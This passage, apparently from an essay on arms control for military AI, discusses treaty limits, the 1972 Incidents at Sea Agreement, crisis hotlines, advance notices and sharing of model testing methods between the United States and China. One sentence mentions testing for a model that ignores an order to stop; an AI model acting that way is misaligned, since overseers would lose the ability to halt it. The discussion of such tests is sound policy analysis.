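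The landmine treaty's restraining effect has weakened under military pressure. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia might lose the same countries first. It could still set a standard for most of the world and discourage companies from selling the worst weapons, but it would not restrain the United States, China and Russia, whose rivalry causes the most concern.

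### Hotlines, incident notices and shared tests

Smaller steps do not require any state to give up a weapon, so a state loses little if its rival breaks its word. In terms of the stag hunt, they raise the payoff for a state that shows restraint when its rival does not.

The best model for an agreement on military AI is probably the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had often harassed each other, and some had collided. The two governments agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks, use common signals and meet every year to discuss complaints, but they did not limit the size of their navies. The meetings continued even when relations were very bad. The agreement did not end all dangerous behaviour, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

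In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It could require each side to mark its uncrewed vessels, keep them a set distance from the other's ships and explain in advance how they respond when approached. Each navy could see whether the other was complying. An autonomous vessel may follow such rules more reliably than an angry captain, if its programmers have anticipated the situation.

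A crisis hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. China has treated military communication more as a reward for good relations than as a way to manage crises. It suspended several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The new AI channel could fail in the same way unless both governments agree beforehand to keep answering it during political disputes.

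Advance notices avoid part of this problem because states send them before a crisis begins. The United States and Russia notify each other of long-range missile launches, and so do Russia and China. The United States and China have no such agreement, though China warned the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Similar notices could cover large trials of autonomous boats or aircraft near another country's forces. After an accidental attack, a quick message that nobody had ordered it would help only if the other side believed it. That would be more likely if the other side had received honest reports of smaller accidents before.

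Sharing testing methods is the most unusual of these steps, because better tests could also make a rival's weapons more effective. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges are safest when they cover faults that endanger both countries, such as a model that ignores an order to stop. Neither army would want to share tests that could help the other hit moving ships more reliably.

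The United States once took a similar risk with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it fitted many of its bombs with coded locks, so that soldiers could not use them without permission. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. Such locks made Soviet weapons safer without making them more destructive, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.
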